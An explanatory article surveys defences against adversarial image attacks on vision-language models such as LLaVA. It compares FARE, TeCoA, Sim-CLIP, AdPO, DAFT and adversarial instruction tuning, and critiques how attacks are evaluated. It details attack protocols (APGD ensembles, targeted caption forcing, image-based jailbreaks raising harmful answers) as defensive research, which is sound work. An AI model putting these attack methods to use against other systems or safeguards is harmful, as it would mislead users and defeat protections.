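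A defense that lowers quality affects every user, while attacks affect few. On VQAv2, Wang and colleagues measured 71.5% clean accuracy with ordinary CLIP and 66.4% with FARE. Under attack at 4/255, the figures were 0.3% and 30.5%. If a service received 100,000 images, 100 of them adversarial, switching to FARE would lose roughly 5,100 correct answers on clean images and gain about 30 on attacked ones. The switch would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer caused by an attacker did about 170 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That may well be true for a phishing link or a moderation system, but it seems unlikely for a photo album.

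### How a weak test flatters a defence

In the weaker of the two tests that Malik and colleagues ran, APGD works for 100 iterations at half precision (16 bits per number) against a single human caption. The stronger one, APGD-Ensemble, comes from *Robust CLIP*. For captions, it works as follows:

1. Run 100 iterations of APGD at half precision against one of the five human captions, then score the model's new caption with CIDEr.
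2. Stop attacking the image if the score is below 10 on COCO, or below 2 on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs.
3. Repeat with the other human captions on the images that are left.
4. Attack the survivors again at single precision (32 bits), using the human caption that led to the lowest score and starting from the altered image it produced.

On question-answering tasks, the attack uses the five most common human answers and continues until the score is zero. It then tries to force the model to give the answers "Maybe" and "Word".

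Scores fell sharply under the ensemble. At 8/255, LLaVA with FARE averaged 38.98 CIDEr on COCO and Flickr30k under the single attack and 13.03 under the ensemble. Its average accuracy on four question-answering datasets fell from 25.9% to 14.2%. AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder of the same size whose web-scale pretraining included attacked images, fell less on captions, from 64.1 to 41.6. FARE scored about three fifths as much as AdvXLCLIP-L under the single attack but less than a third as much under the ensemble, so a weak attack can also make two defences look closer than they are.

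Schlarmann and colleagues found the same effect two years earlier. They put FARE into OpenFlamingo and attacked 200 COCO images at 4/255. The model scored 55.6 under the single-caption attack from 2023 and 21.7 under the ensemble. With ordinary CLIP, the scores were 2.9 and 1.1. Because an undefended model scores near zero under either attack, testing with the weaker one exaggerates the benefit of the defence. The older attack already ran at single precision, so the ensemble's extra captions probably matter more than its extra precision. The ensemble was also faster, averaging 40 minutes compared with more than five hours, because it runs the slow steps only on images where the fast ones have failed.

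FARE's published results already used the ensemble, at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Malik and colleagues doubled the larger budget, which FARE had also used in training, and retrained the encoder for larger images. Their results therefore don't show that FARE was oversold.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues had reported that changing the text prompt, for example by adding a warning that the image might be adversarial, made ordinary VLMs more robust without retraining. They tested this with the single attack. Malik and colleagues tried four such prompts against the stronger ensemble of attacks, and the gains were marginal on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP.

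Scores can differ between papers even when the protocol is the same. Wang and colleagues also used the ensemble pipeline, but FARE averaged 23.4 at 8/255 on the same two captioning datasets in their tests, compared with 13.0 in Malik and colleagues' tests. The teams drew different random images and used differently trained copies of FARE, so a gap of a few points between papers means little.

A fair evaluation includes clean and attacked scores, with a measure of usefulness next to every attack success rate. It states the attack's budget, number of iterations and precision, and how many correct answers the attack targeted. It also shows that the attack breaks the undefended model. At 2/255, Schlarmann and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded on only 59.3% of attempts against ordinary LLaVA with 500 iterations, but on 100% with 10,000.

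A report should also state the number of trials and the encoder's size and input resolution. Wang and colleagues report a 0% attack success rate at 4/255, but this comes from 60 attempts per model, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Their encoder is also larger than the CLIP, TeCoA and FARE encoders they compare it with, and it takes higher-resolution images than those TeCoA and FARE trained on. These differences probably explain part of its lead.

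### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Most hardened models do worse on clean images, and the drop tends to grow with the size of the perturbations used in training. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE at 2/255 and at 4/255 and averaged LLaVA's scores over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. With ordinary CLIP, LLaVA averaged 76.2 on clean images and 1.0 under attack at 4/255. With FARE trained at 2/255, it averaged 71.1 on clean images and 20.1 under the same attack, and with FARE trained at 4/255, it averaged 65.0 and 26.3. Developers can choose how much clean performance to give up for robustness, but researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

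*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) argues that the conflict between the two can be inherent. It proves that in a simple setting, even with infinite data, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one rely on different features.

A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose each picture carries one strong cue, +1 or −1, which points to the right label 95% of the time. It also carries 400 faint cues, each equal to 0.15 in the right direction plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the faint cues cancels most of the noise and gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every cue by 0.3 turns each 0.15 into −0.15, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The same shift is too small to flip the strong cue, so a classifier that uses only that cue is 95% accurate with or without an attack. More training pictures would not remove this trade-off,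 because it exists even when the developer knows exactly how both kinds of cue behave.

Photographs may be different, because people still recognise a horse after every pixel value has moved by four steps, so the robust cues must be good enough to name it. On this view, adversarial training loses accuracy because robust cues are harder to learn. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) attributes the loss in practice to too few examples, and reports that extra unlabelled data is enough to reduce it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) measured the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail photographs in ten classes. The gap shrank as the labelled training set grew, which suggests that it could disappear with infinite data.

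The trade-off between accuracy and robustness may depend on the amount of training data. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a case in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, yet learning the robust one takes an exponential amount of data. In their experiments on datasets such as CIFAR-10, the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance. They also found faint directions in the data that help an ordinary classifier but that a robust one can't use, like the faint cues in the toy case. If they are right, the trade-off is not inherent, but a developer with a realistic amount of data may never have enough to avoid it.

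The evidence from VLMs mostly favours the data explanation. In Malik and colleagues' tests on clean COCO images, LLaVA scored 121.3 with ordinary CLIP, 108.7 with FARE, which had only brief fine-tuning on ImageNet, and 120.3 with AdvXLCLIP-L, which had web-scale adversarial pretraining. On TextVQA, where the model has to read words in the picture, the scores were 42.9%, 31.0% and 39.0% respectively. Reading small print may depend more on faint cues than naming a horse does, which would explain why adversarial training lowers scores more on TextVQA.

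However, AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on different images than CLIP, and better data could hide a loss in clean performance caused by adversarial training. A decisive test would compare it with an otherwise identical encoder trained on the same data without attacks. Wang and colleagues come close to such a test for the later stage of training, because ΔLLaVA and Δ²LLaVA⁸ start from the same encoder. The extra adversarial training at 8/255 raised the COCO score under attacks of that strength from 76.4 to 81.3, but lowered the clean score from 120.1 to 108.6.

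## Is it enough to harden the image encoder?

Retraining only the image encoder takes much less compute than adversarially training a whole VLM, and a developer doesn't have to repeat it for every model. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo use the same frozen CLIP encoder, so one hardened copy can replace the original in both. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that hardening CLIP this way takes about 0.2% of the compute used to train it originally.

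LLaVA's projection layer and language model were trained to use the original encoder's vectors, and they are not retrained when a hardened encoder replaces it. The new encoder therefore has to resist attacks while still producing vectors that the rest of the model can use.

### Keeping the vectors readable

Mao and colleagues introduced the earliest of these methods, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in 2023. It trains CLIP in its role as a classifier, where the score of category $k$ is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the vector that CLIP's text encoder ψ gives the category's phrase $t_k$:

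$$f_k(x) = \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))$$

For each training picture, PGD searches for the change that most increases the label loss. The update then adjusts the image encoder φ so that the altered picture again matches the text of its correct category, which is one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two faults in this loss. It depends only on those 1,000 phrases, so the training can distort how the encoder represents anything else. After TeCoA training at 4/255, CLIP's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 37.9% on a dataset of car models, and from 79.2% to 38.4% on a dataset of flower species. The loss also doesn't depend on the length of the image vector. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40), for example, have the same cosine with any text because they point the same way. But LLaVA uses the vector without rescaling it, and one ten times longer than usual is unfamiliar input.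 Retraining the projection layer could correct the lengths, but then the new encoder could no longer simply be swapped in.

Their own method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings, 2024), uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and trains the new one to give an attacked picture the vector that the original gave the clean picture:

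$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| \phi_{\text{org}}(x) - \phi(x + \delta) \big\|^2$$

The allowed changes include leaving the picture unaltered (δ = 0), so the loss is never smaller than the new encoder's drift on clean input. Reducing the loss therefore improves robustness and keeps the encoder compatible with LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that small drift preserves CLIP's matching of pictures with text. The cosine similarity between the picture and any phrase changes by at most $2/\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2$ times the drift, so if a vector of length 10 moves by 0.5, no cosine changes by more than 0.1.

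FARE can train on any set of images, but for a fair comparison the team trained both FARE and TeCoA on ImageNet, with two passes through the data and ten PGD steps per batch. The table shows the results at two training budgets. The scores for captioning, TextVQA (questions about text in images) and POPE (a test for invented objects) come from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Label accuracy is the encoder's own average over 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

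| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | Label accuracy, clean | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 73.1% | 84.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 24.1% | 60.0% | 75.9 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 31.9% | 67.0% | 80.8 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 20.7% | 54.2% | 72.2 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 27.6% | 61.1% | 76.3 |

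FARE beats TeCoA in every column at the same training budget, but it still loses about a quarter of the accuracy on TextVQA when trained at 4/255. This may be because its loss compares only one summary vector per image, while LLaVA uses 576 vectors, one for each patch of the image. The training protects these patch vectors only indirectly, and reading small print depends on them.

A hardened encoder stops an attacker from dictating the output, at least at small perturbation budgets. Schlarmann and colleagues made 150 attempts at 4/255 to force one of six sentences on LLaVA, each with 10,000 iterations. All 150 succeeded with ordinary CLIP, three with FARE trained at 2/255, and none with FARE trained at 4/255. Images the team had altered to fool OpenFlamingo also failed against the hardened encoder. They cut ordinary LLaVA's caption score to 25.5, but LLaVA with FARE trained at 4/255 scored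 108.8 on them.

Against jailbreaks, FARE roughly restored the model's usual behaviour. With an unaltered picture, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 of 40 harmful prompts with ordinary CLIP and to 13 with FARE. A picture altered at 16/255 raised the count to 24 with CLIP and 15 with FARE. At 64/255, the count rose to 23 even with FARE. Hardening the image encoder does nothing about the prompts themselves, which are text, and the team warns that testing only one jailbreak attack may overstate the protection.

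Hossain and Imteaj's Sim-CLIP (2024) is another method that trains without labels. In what they call "siamese" training, a clean picture and its attacked version go through the same network, which is trained to give them similar outputs. Like FARE, Sim-CLIP keeps the encoder close to CLIP's original vectors.

Neither Sim-CLIP nor FARE is better on every test, and the choice between them seems to matter less than what they have in common. Malik and colleagues retrained both at 4/255 and tested them under the ensemble attack at 8/255. Sim-CLIP averaged 11.2 on captions and FARE 13.0, but Sim-CLIP did better on VQAv2, with 21.8% to FARE's 19.1%. On clean TextVQA questions, Sim-CLIP lost more, scoring 24.9% to FARE's 31.0%.

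### From vectors to preferred answers

FARE's loss treats all drift of the same length alike. A shift that turns "horses" into "giraffes" costs no more than an equally long shift that leaves the caption unchanged. A loss computed from the model's answers would tell these apart. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, built one from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on people's preferences. (This is a different team from the one behind LLaVA.)

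DPO starts from pairs of answers to the same input $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. An older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model on such pairs and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the reward model is unnecessary. They defined the reward by comparing the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

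$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

An answer has a high reward if training has made it more probable than it was. The constant β sets the scale, and $Z(x)$ depends only on the input. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, then gives the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Both answers share the input, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. The loss is the negative logarithm of the remaining probability:

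$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

At the start, the two copies are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2, making it about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, making it about one-twentieth as probable as before. With β = 0.1, the term in the brackets is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so its σ is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47.

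Only the gap between the log-ratios matters. Values of −1 and −6 would also give 0.47, although the preferred answer would then be less probable than at the start.

AdPO produces its pairs without any human judgments:

1. For each ImageNet picture, ten PGD steps within 2/255 push the encoder's output as far as possible from the original CLIP vector. FARE trains against the same attack.
2. A small VLM describes the clean picture and the attacked one, in reply to a prompt such as "What is the content of the image?". Its clean-image answer becomes $y_w$ and its attacked-image answer becomes $y_l$.
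3. The update changes only the image encoder.

The loss for these pairs, which Liu and colleagues call preferred image optimisation, puts each answer with its own picture. The text prompt is the same throughout, so the formulas leave it out:

$$L_{\text{PIO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\text{adv}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_{\text{adv}})} \right)$$

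Unlike in DPO, the two answers here belong to different inputs. The $Z$ terms therefore no longer cancel, and DPO's derivation of a preference probability doesn't carry over. The loss may still train a good encoder, but only experiments can show that.

AdPO also has a practical problem once training begins to work. Suppose the model now correctly answers "two horses" to both the clean picture and the attacked one. Unless the encoder already gives both pictures the same vectors, the loss would still fall if that answer became more probable on the clean picture and less probable on the attacked one, so training would discourage a correct answer on the attacked picture. Liu and colleagues write that when the two answers are indistinguishable, there is no preference between them and no update, which is true of ordinary DPO but not of AdPO in this case.

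The loss needs a counterweight, and AdPO has one in a further term, adversarial image optimisation. The team added it for related reasons. Nothing in the preference loss directly makes the right answer more likely on an attacked picture, and earlier research had found that DPO can teach a VLM to prefer certain wordings whatever the picture shows. The new term raises the probability of each token of the clean-image answer when the model sees the attacked picture:

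$$L_{\text{AIO}} = -\sum_{t} \text{sg}(p_t) \log p_t, \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(y_w^t \mid x_{\text{adv}}, y_w^{<t})$$

Without the factor $\text{sg}(p_t)$, this would be the usual training loss on attacked pictures. Here sg stands for "stop gradient", which means that the update treats this copy of $p_t$ as a fixed weight. If the attack has cut the probability of "horses" to 0.01, the weight reduces the token's loss from 4.61 to 0.046 and its contribution to the encoder's gradient by the same factor of 100. A token with probability 0.5 keeps half its contribution. Liu and colleagues borrowed this weighting, called dynamic fine-tuning, because the ordinary loss tends to overfit. The choice is surprising for a defence because it gives the least weight to the words that the attack has damaged most.

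The full loss is $L_{\text{PIO}} + \lambda L_{\text{AIO}}$ with λ = 1.

### Training small and testing large

Computing this loss requires a language model, so training only the encoder saves less computation than it otherwise would. Liu and colleagues limited the extra computation by using TinyLLaVA, which joins LLaVA's type of CLIP encoder to a language model of only 450 million parameters. They then moved the hardened encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model was not used in the training. The small model's performance is mediocre, with a clean COCO score of 90.3, but the encoder only has to learn to give the same answer with and without the attack. Fine-tuning the full small model instead lowered clean accuracy after the transfer from 73.6% to 72.3% and robust accuracy from 52.3% to 50.4%, probably because the encoder had adapted to the small language model.

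The *AdPO* preprint (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used the ordinary token loss on attacked pictures. The version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, introduced the weighting. All the hardened encoders in this table were trained at 2/255, and the scores are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
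| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 109.9 | 31.0 | 31.9% | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 111.2 | 31.8 | 32.5% | 72.4% | 23.8% |
| AdPO, 2025 preprint | 114.3 | 40.7 | 32.2% | 71.9% | 23.1% |
| AdPO, ICLR 2026 | 115.3 | 47.6 | 35.5% | 73.6% | 37.6% |

By these figures, AdPO lost almost no performance on clean pictures. It scored 115.3 on COCO, compared with 115.5 for ordinary CLIP, and its 47.6 under attack was far above FARE's 31.0. Training FARE at 4/255 raised its score under attack to 40.9 but lowered its clean score to 102.4, both still below AdPO's. On POPE, AdPO scored 83.7 and ordinary CLIP scored 84.5. On Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different kind of encoder, AdPO left the clean COCO score at about 124 and scored 78.3 under attack, compared with 61.8 for FARE.

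AdPO failed when the attacker's sentence was close to the truth. In two examples, the attacker described people walking down a busy street as playing there, and a woman holding a white frisbee as holding a white plate. The model with AdPO's encoder wrote both false captions word for word. AdPO resisted all 100 attempts in the main targeted test, which used sentences such as "An earthquake is about to happen". Slightly false captions are easier to force than absurd ones, and users are less likely to notice them.

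The size of AdPO's lead is uncertain. On attacked VQAv2 questions, the preprint's version scored 23.1%, about the same as FARE's 23.0%, while the later version scored 37.6%. If nothing else changed, reweighting one part of the loss produced the entire gain. The ICLR paper tests this with an unweighted loss, which gives 70.0% on clean questions and 41.1% under attack. But those two numbers match the preprint's VQAv2 results for a model trained at 4/255 and tested at 2/255, whereas the weighted model was trained at 2/255. The experiment therefore seems to have changed the perturbation budget used in training as well as the weighting.

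The baselines are a bigger concern. The AdPO paper's scores for ordinary CLIP, TeCoA and FARE match to the decimal those that Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them. They describe running 100 attack iterations against each of five reference answers, but don't mention the higher-precision stage or the forced wrong answers of the 2024 attack. If they left these out, AdPO faced a weaker attack than the baselines.

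### A retest and a possible ceiling

In June 2026, Malik and colleagues published an independent comparison of AdPO and FARE. They ran the ensemble attack on LLaVA with each method, on COCO and VQAv2, at 4/255 and 8/255. AdPO improved on FARE with and without an attack, but they describe both as "similarly limited" under the ensemble. In their tests, FARE scored only 17.9 on COCO at 8/255. Liu and colleagues had reported a wide gap at the same budget, with 42.5 for AdPO and 25.2 for FARE. The retest probably doesn't establish how well the ICLR version of AdPO performs, because Malik and colleagues cite the preprint, which lacks the weighted loss.

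Malik and colleagues found that targeted attacks, which try to make the model output a sentence the attacker chose, also largely succeeded against LLaVA with FARE at the larger budget of 8/255. A hardened encoder is therefore a reasonable defence against a stranger who hides a phishing message in a picture with changes too small to see. But it is not enough to keep descriptions accurate under attack, or to stop an attacker who can make larger changes.

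Malik and colleagues argue that an encoder can only become so robust if it must stay close to CLIP's vectors, as the swap requires. The toy case from the previous section, with one strong cue and 400 faint ones, suggests how this could happen. CLIP's vector presumably records both the strong cue and the faint ones. FARE trains the new encoder to reproduce that vector after an attacker has reversed the faint cues, but the altered picture may no longer contain the information needed to do it. An encoder free to choose its own vectors could drop the faint cues, and LLaVA could learn to manage without them.

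This fits FARE and Sim-CLIP better than AdPO, whose loss doesn't include the distance from CLIP's vectors. AdPO's encoder is tied to those vectors indirectly, through language models that can only interpret vectors like CLIP's.

Malik and colleagues' main evidence for the ceiling is that encoders adversarially trained from the start of pretraining, with LLaVA retrained around them, did much better under the ensemble attack. But those encoders also saw far more attacked images than FARE, which made only two passes through ImageNet. In the same tests, a smaller encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, with no tie to CLIP, averaged 7.3 on captions under the ensemble attack, below FARE's 13.0. Removing the tie to CLIP is therefore not enough, and the amount and kind of training data may matter more. Running FARE's loss on web-scale data would help separate the effect of the data from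 that of the tie to CLIP.

### Adding captions as a second signal

A newer method keeps the tie to CLIP and adds language to the training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, combine two supervision signals in a method they call DAFT. (They are not the team behind *Double Visual Defense*.) The visual signal is FARE's squared distance between the attacked picture's vector and the original clean one. The semantic signal compares the attacked picture with written captions, which describe a scene more fully than TeCoA's class names:

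$$L_{\text{sem}} = \max\big( \cos(\phi(x_{\text{adv}}), \psi(t^-)) - \cos(\phi(x_{\text{adv}}), \psi(t^+)) + a,\; 0 \big)$$

Here $t^+$ is the picture's own caption, and $t^-$ is whichever other caption in the batch of 64 lies closest to the attacked picture. With the margin $a$ = 0.2, the loss reaches zero only when the right caption's cosine is at least 0.2 higher than the wrong one's. If the cosines are 0.25 for the right caption and 0.15 for the wrong one, the loss is 0.10. The total loss is $L_{\text{sem}}$ plus half the visual loss, and during training PGD searches for the change to the picture that increases this total most.

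The team trained DAFT on COCO captions at 4/255 and retrained the competing methods on the same pictures. They then tried different combinations of the signals, testing LLaVA at 2/255 on two captioning and four question-answering datasets:

| Training signal | Captions (average CIDEr) | Questions (average accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual and class names | 26.3 | 25.9% |
| Captions alone | 30.1 | 24.2% |
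| Visual alone | 39.2 | 29.0% |
| Visual and captions (DAFT) | 41.5 | 30.1% |

The visual signal alone gives the same scores as FARE, as expected, since the loss is the same. Adding class names to it lowers the caption score by almost 13 points, which supports Schlarmann and colleagues' criticism of TeCoA. Captions alone do worse than the visual signal alone. Without retraining LLaVA on the new encoder, letting the encoder's embeddings move further from the original CLIP's seems to lower robustness, even if keeping them close also limits how high robustness can go.

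When the team compared each attacked picture with the least similar caption in the batch, the average caption score fell to 6.7, which is hard to reconcile with this table. The correct caption should easily match the picture better than that one, so the semantic loss should quickly reach zero and leave only the visual signal to guide training. The visual signal scored 39.2 by itself, so perhaps this test left it out.

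DAFT has not been tested against the full ensemble attack. Wang and colleagues ran 100 iterations of APGD at half precision, then 100 at single precision on the pictures that the first round had not broken. This is stronger than the single attack in Malik and colleagues' tests, but they do not mention using several reference captions per picture or forcing wrong answers. They also tested perturbations only up to 4/255 and did not compare DAFT with AdPO or Sim-CLIP.

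Even under this attack, DAFT's advantage over FARE is small. At 4/255, DAFT's average caption score was 32.7, compared with 30.6 for FARE, and its accuracy on questions was 24.5%, compared with 23.6%. On clean input, DAFT did worse than FARE, scoring 80.8 instead of 82.7 on captions and 47.5% instead of 48.1% on questions. Its loss on clean captions was about as large as its gain on attacked ones. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, training FARE with a larger perturbation budget traded clean performance for robustness at a similar rate, so a slightly larger budget might have improved robustness as much as DAFT's use of captions did.

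## What does adversarial training on the model's own sentences add?

FARE, AdPO and DAFT change only the image encoder, so LLaVA's language model never trains on attacked pictures. In adversarial instruction tuning, it trains on them while LLaVA learns to answer questions. Wang and colleagues introduced this method in *Double Visual Defense*, and Malik and colleagues tried it in their 2026 comparison. Malik's group had earlier avoided adversarial training of the whole model in *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) because they considered it to require too much computation and to damage visual reasoning too much.

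### One step of the tuning

Ordinary instruction tuning gives LLaVA a picture, a question and a reference answer, and adjusts the weights to make the answer's tokens more probable. The adversarial version does this with min-max training. Suppose the picture shows horses and the reference answer is "Two horses". PGD uses gradients through the whole model to alter the picture so that this answer becomes less likely, perhaps lowering the probability of "horses" from 0.9 to 0.1. The weight update then makes the answer more probable on the altered picture.

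FARE's attack maximizes the shift in the encoder's vector, while this one maximizes the damage to the answer. The projection layer and the language model can also learn to compensate for damage that remains in the encoder's output. For example, the projection layer might learn to shrink the directions along which attacked vectors usually move.

Both teams train with fewer computing resources by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's large weight matrices unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Malik and colleagues keep the encoder frozen by default, while Wang and colleagues train it at one-twentieth of the learning rate they use for the rest of the model.

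### Attacks from the start of pretraining

Neither team gets good results by starting from ordinary CLIP. Wang and colleagues start from ΔCLIP, an image encoder that they trained from scratch on attacked pictures. CLIP's training gives the encoder a batch of pictures with their captions and rewards it for matching each picture to its own caption. For picture $x_i$ and caption $t_i$, half of the loss is

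$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x_i),\, \psi(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x_i),\, \psi(t_k))/\tau}}$$

and the other half does the same from captions to pictures. Here φ is the image encoder, ψ is the text encoder, the sum runs over all the captions in the batch, and τ is a number that training adjusts to set how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The attack changes the pictures to raise this loss, so that the horses match somebody else's caption, and the update then restores the right match.

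TeCoA's loss has almost the same form, but its texts are always the same 1,000 class names. ΔCLIP trains on DataComp-1B, a public collection of captioned web images, using equal parts original and machine-written captions. Wang and colleagues trained the text encoder on clean data beforehand and froze it. They also added a captioning loss because early experiments suggested it helped both clean and robust performance.

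The training ran in three stages:

| Stage | Picture size | Samples | PGD steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 |

Training on small pictures first saves much compute. The encoder processes 64 squares for a 112-pixel picture and 576 for a 336-pixel one. If compute grows with the number of squares and the number of passes through the network, the first stage takes about half of the total, although it covers 89% of the samples. Running every sample at full size with four PGD steps would take roughly nine times as much compute. Even so, training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. FARE's two passes through ImageNet cover about 2.6 million pictures, less than one two-thousandth as many.

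As a classifier, ΔCLIP keeps much of its accuracy under attack on many more kinds of picture than encoders trained only briefly on ImageNet. At 4/255, it identified 60.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 35.4% for FARE. On a dataset of car models, it scored 88.0% and FARE scored 12.7%. Wang and colleagues think FARE and TeCoA overfit to ImageNet, and the car result fits that. But web-scale training doesn't make an encoder robust on everything. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, ΔCLIP scored 37.8% on clean images and 5.0% under attack, below both FARE and TeCoA.

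### How much comes from the encoder and how much from the tuning

Wang and colleagues trained ΔLLaVA with LLaVA's ordinary procedure, using ΔCLIP as the encoder. They trained two other models, Δ²LLaVA⁴ and Δ²LLaVA⁸, with adversarial instruction tuning. The attack used in training takes three PGD steps at 4/255 for Δ²LLaVA⁴ and five steps at 8/255 for Δ²LLaVA⁸. Comparing these models shows what adversarial tuning adds once the encoder is robust.

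| Model | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ordinary CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA, FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

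Most of the improvement over FARE comes from the encoder. Under attacks at 8/255, the average captioning score on COCO and Flickr30k rises from 23.4 with FARE to 60.5 with ΔLLaVA, and the stronger tuning in Δ²LLaVA⁸ adds only 2.7 points. The tuning helps more with question answering, where average accuracy on VQAv2 and TextVQA rises from 12.5% with FARE to 29.4% with ΔLLaVA and 37.5% with Δ²LLaVA⁸.

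Stronger tuning doesn't always give better results. Δ²LLaVA⁴ beats Δ²LLaVA⁸ on clean images and on most of the tests at 4/255, and it scores only slightly below ΔLLaVA on clean images. Wang and colleagues claim robustness "at little-to-no cost in clean data performance", which is fair for ΔLLaVA and roughly fair for Δ²LLaVA⁴, but not for Δ²LLaVA⁸, whose score on clean Flickr30k captions drops from 80.0 to 66.0.

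In the table, ΔLLaVA scores 74.8% on clean VQAv2 pictures and ordinary LLaVA 71.5%, probably because of picture size rather than adversarial pretraining. The ordinary model here seems to use a version of CLIP that takes 224-pixel pictures, while ΔCLIP takes 336-pixel ones. In a second set of tests, Wang and colleagues give ordinary LLaVA its usual 336-pixel encoder, and it scores 76.6% on VQAv2 to ΔLLaVA's 75.9%. ΔCLIP's higher resolution and larger size probably also explain part of its lead over FARE.

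Tuning helped most against large targeted attacks. At 16/255, pretraining alone lowered the success rate only from FARE's 65% to 55%, while tuning cut it to 20% for Δ²LLaVA⁴ and 3.3% for Δ²LLaVA⁸. The 3.3% represents two successes in 60 attempts, both with the sentence about a person suffering side effects.

A longer attack might well succeed more often. At 8/255, Wang and colleagues succeeded against FARE in only one of 60 attempts using 5,000 iterations, while Malik and colleagues largely succeeded using 10,000, though with different target sentences and a different copy of FARE.

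The altered pictures also looked different after tuning. In the 16/255 images built against their tuned models, Wang and colleagues could make out parts of the target sentence. PGD has no built-in information about letters, but it seems to have got these models to write the sentence partly by drawing it in the picture. A person might notice the writing, which is an advantage, but the result also suggests that an attacker could skip the optimisation and paste text into the picture. Wang and colleagues propose training on such pictures as a next step.

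On POPE, which tests for invented objects, the average F1 score on clean pictures was 85.9 for ordinary LLaVA, 84.8 for ΔLLaVA, 83.0 for Δ²LLaVA⁸ and 77.8 for FARE. The robust encoder therefore avoids most of FARE's increase in hallucination, but the tuning lowers the score slightly.

### The same comparison with encoders of equal size

Malik and colleagues removed the difference in size by using AdvXLCLIP-L, a robust encoder with the same architecture as ordinary CLIP and FARE.

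They chose their encoders partly with a cheap test. Training a LLaVA around each candidate is slow, so they asked first whether a candidate's vectors contain what CLIP's contain. They froze the candidate $\phi_r$ and trained only a matrix $W$ to turn its vectors into those of CLIP's image encoder $\phi_c$, by minimising

$$L_{\text{align}} = 1 - \cos\big(\phi_c(x),\, W\phi_r(x)\big)$$

averaged over the pictures in each batch. CLIP's text encoder can then label pictures from the translated vectors. If the labels stay right when PGD attacks the pictures at 1/255, the candidate has robust features that also line up with language.

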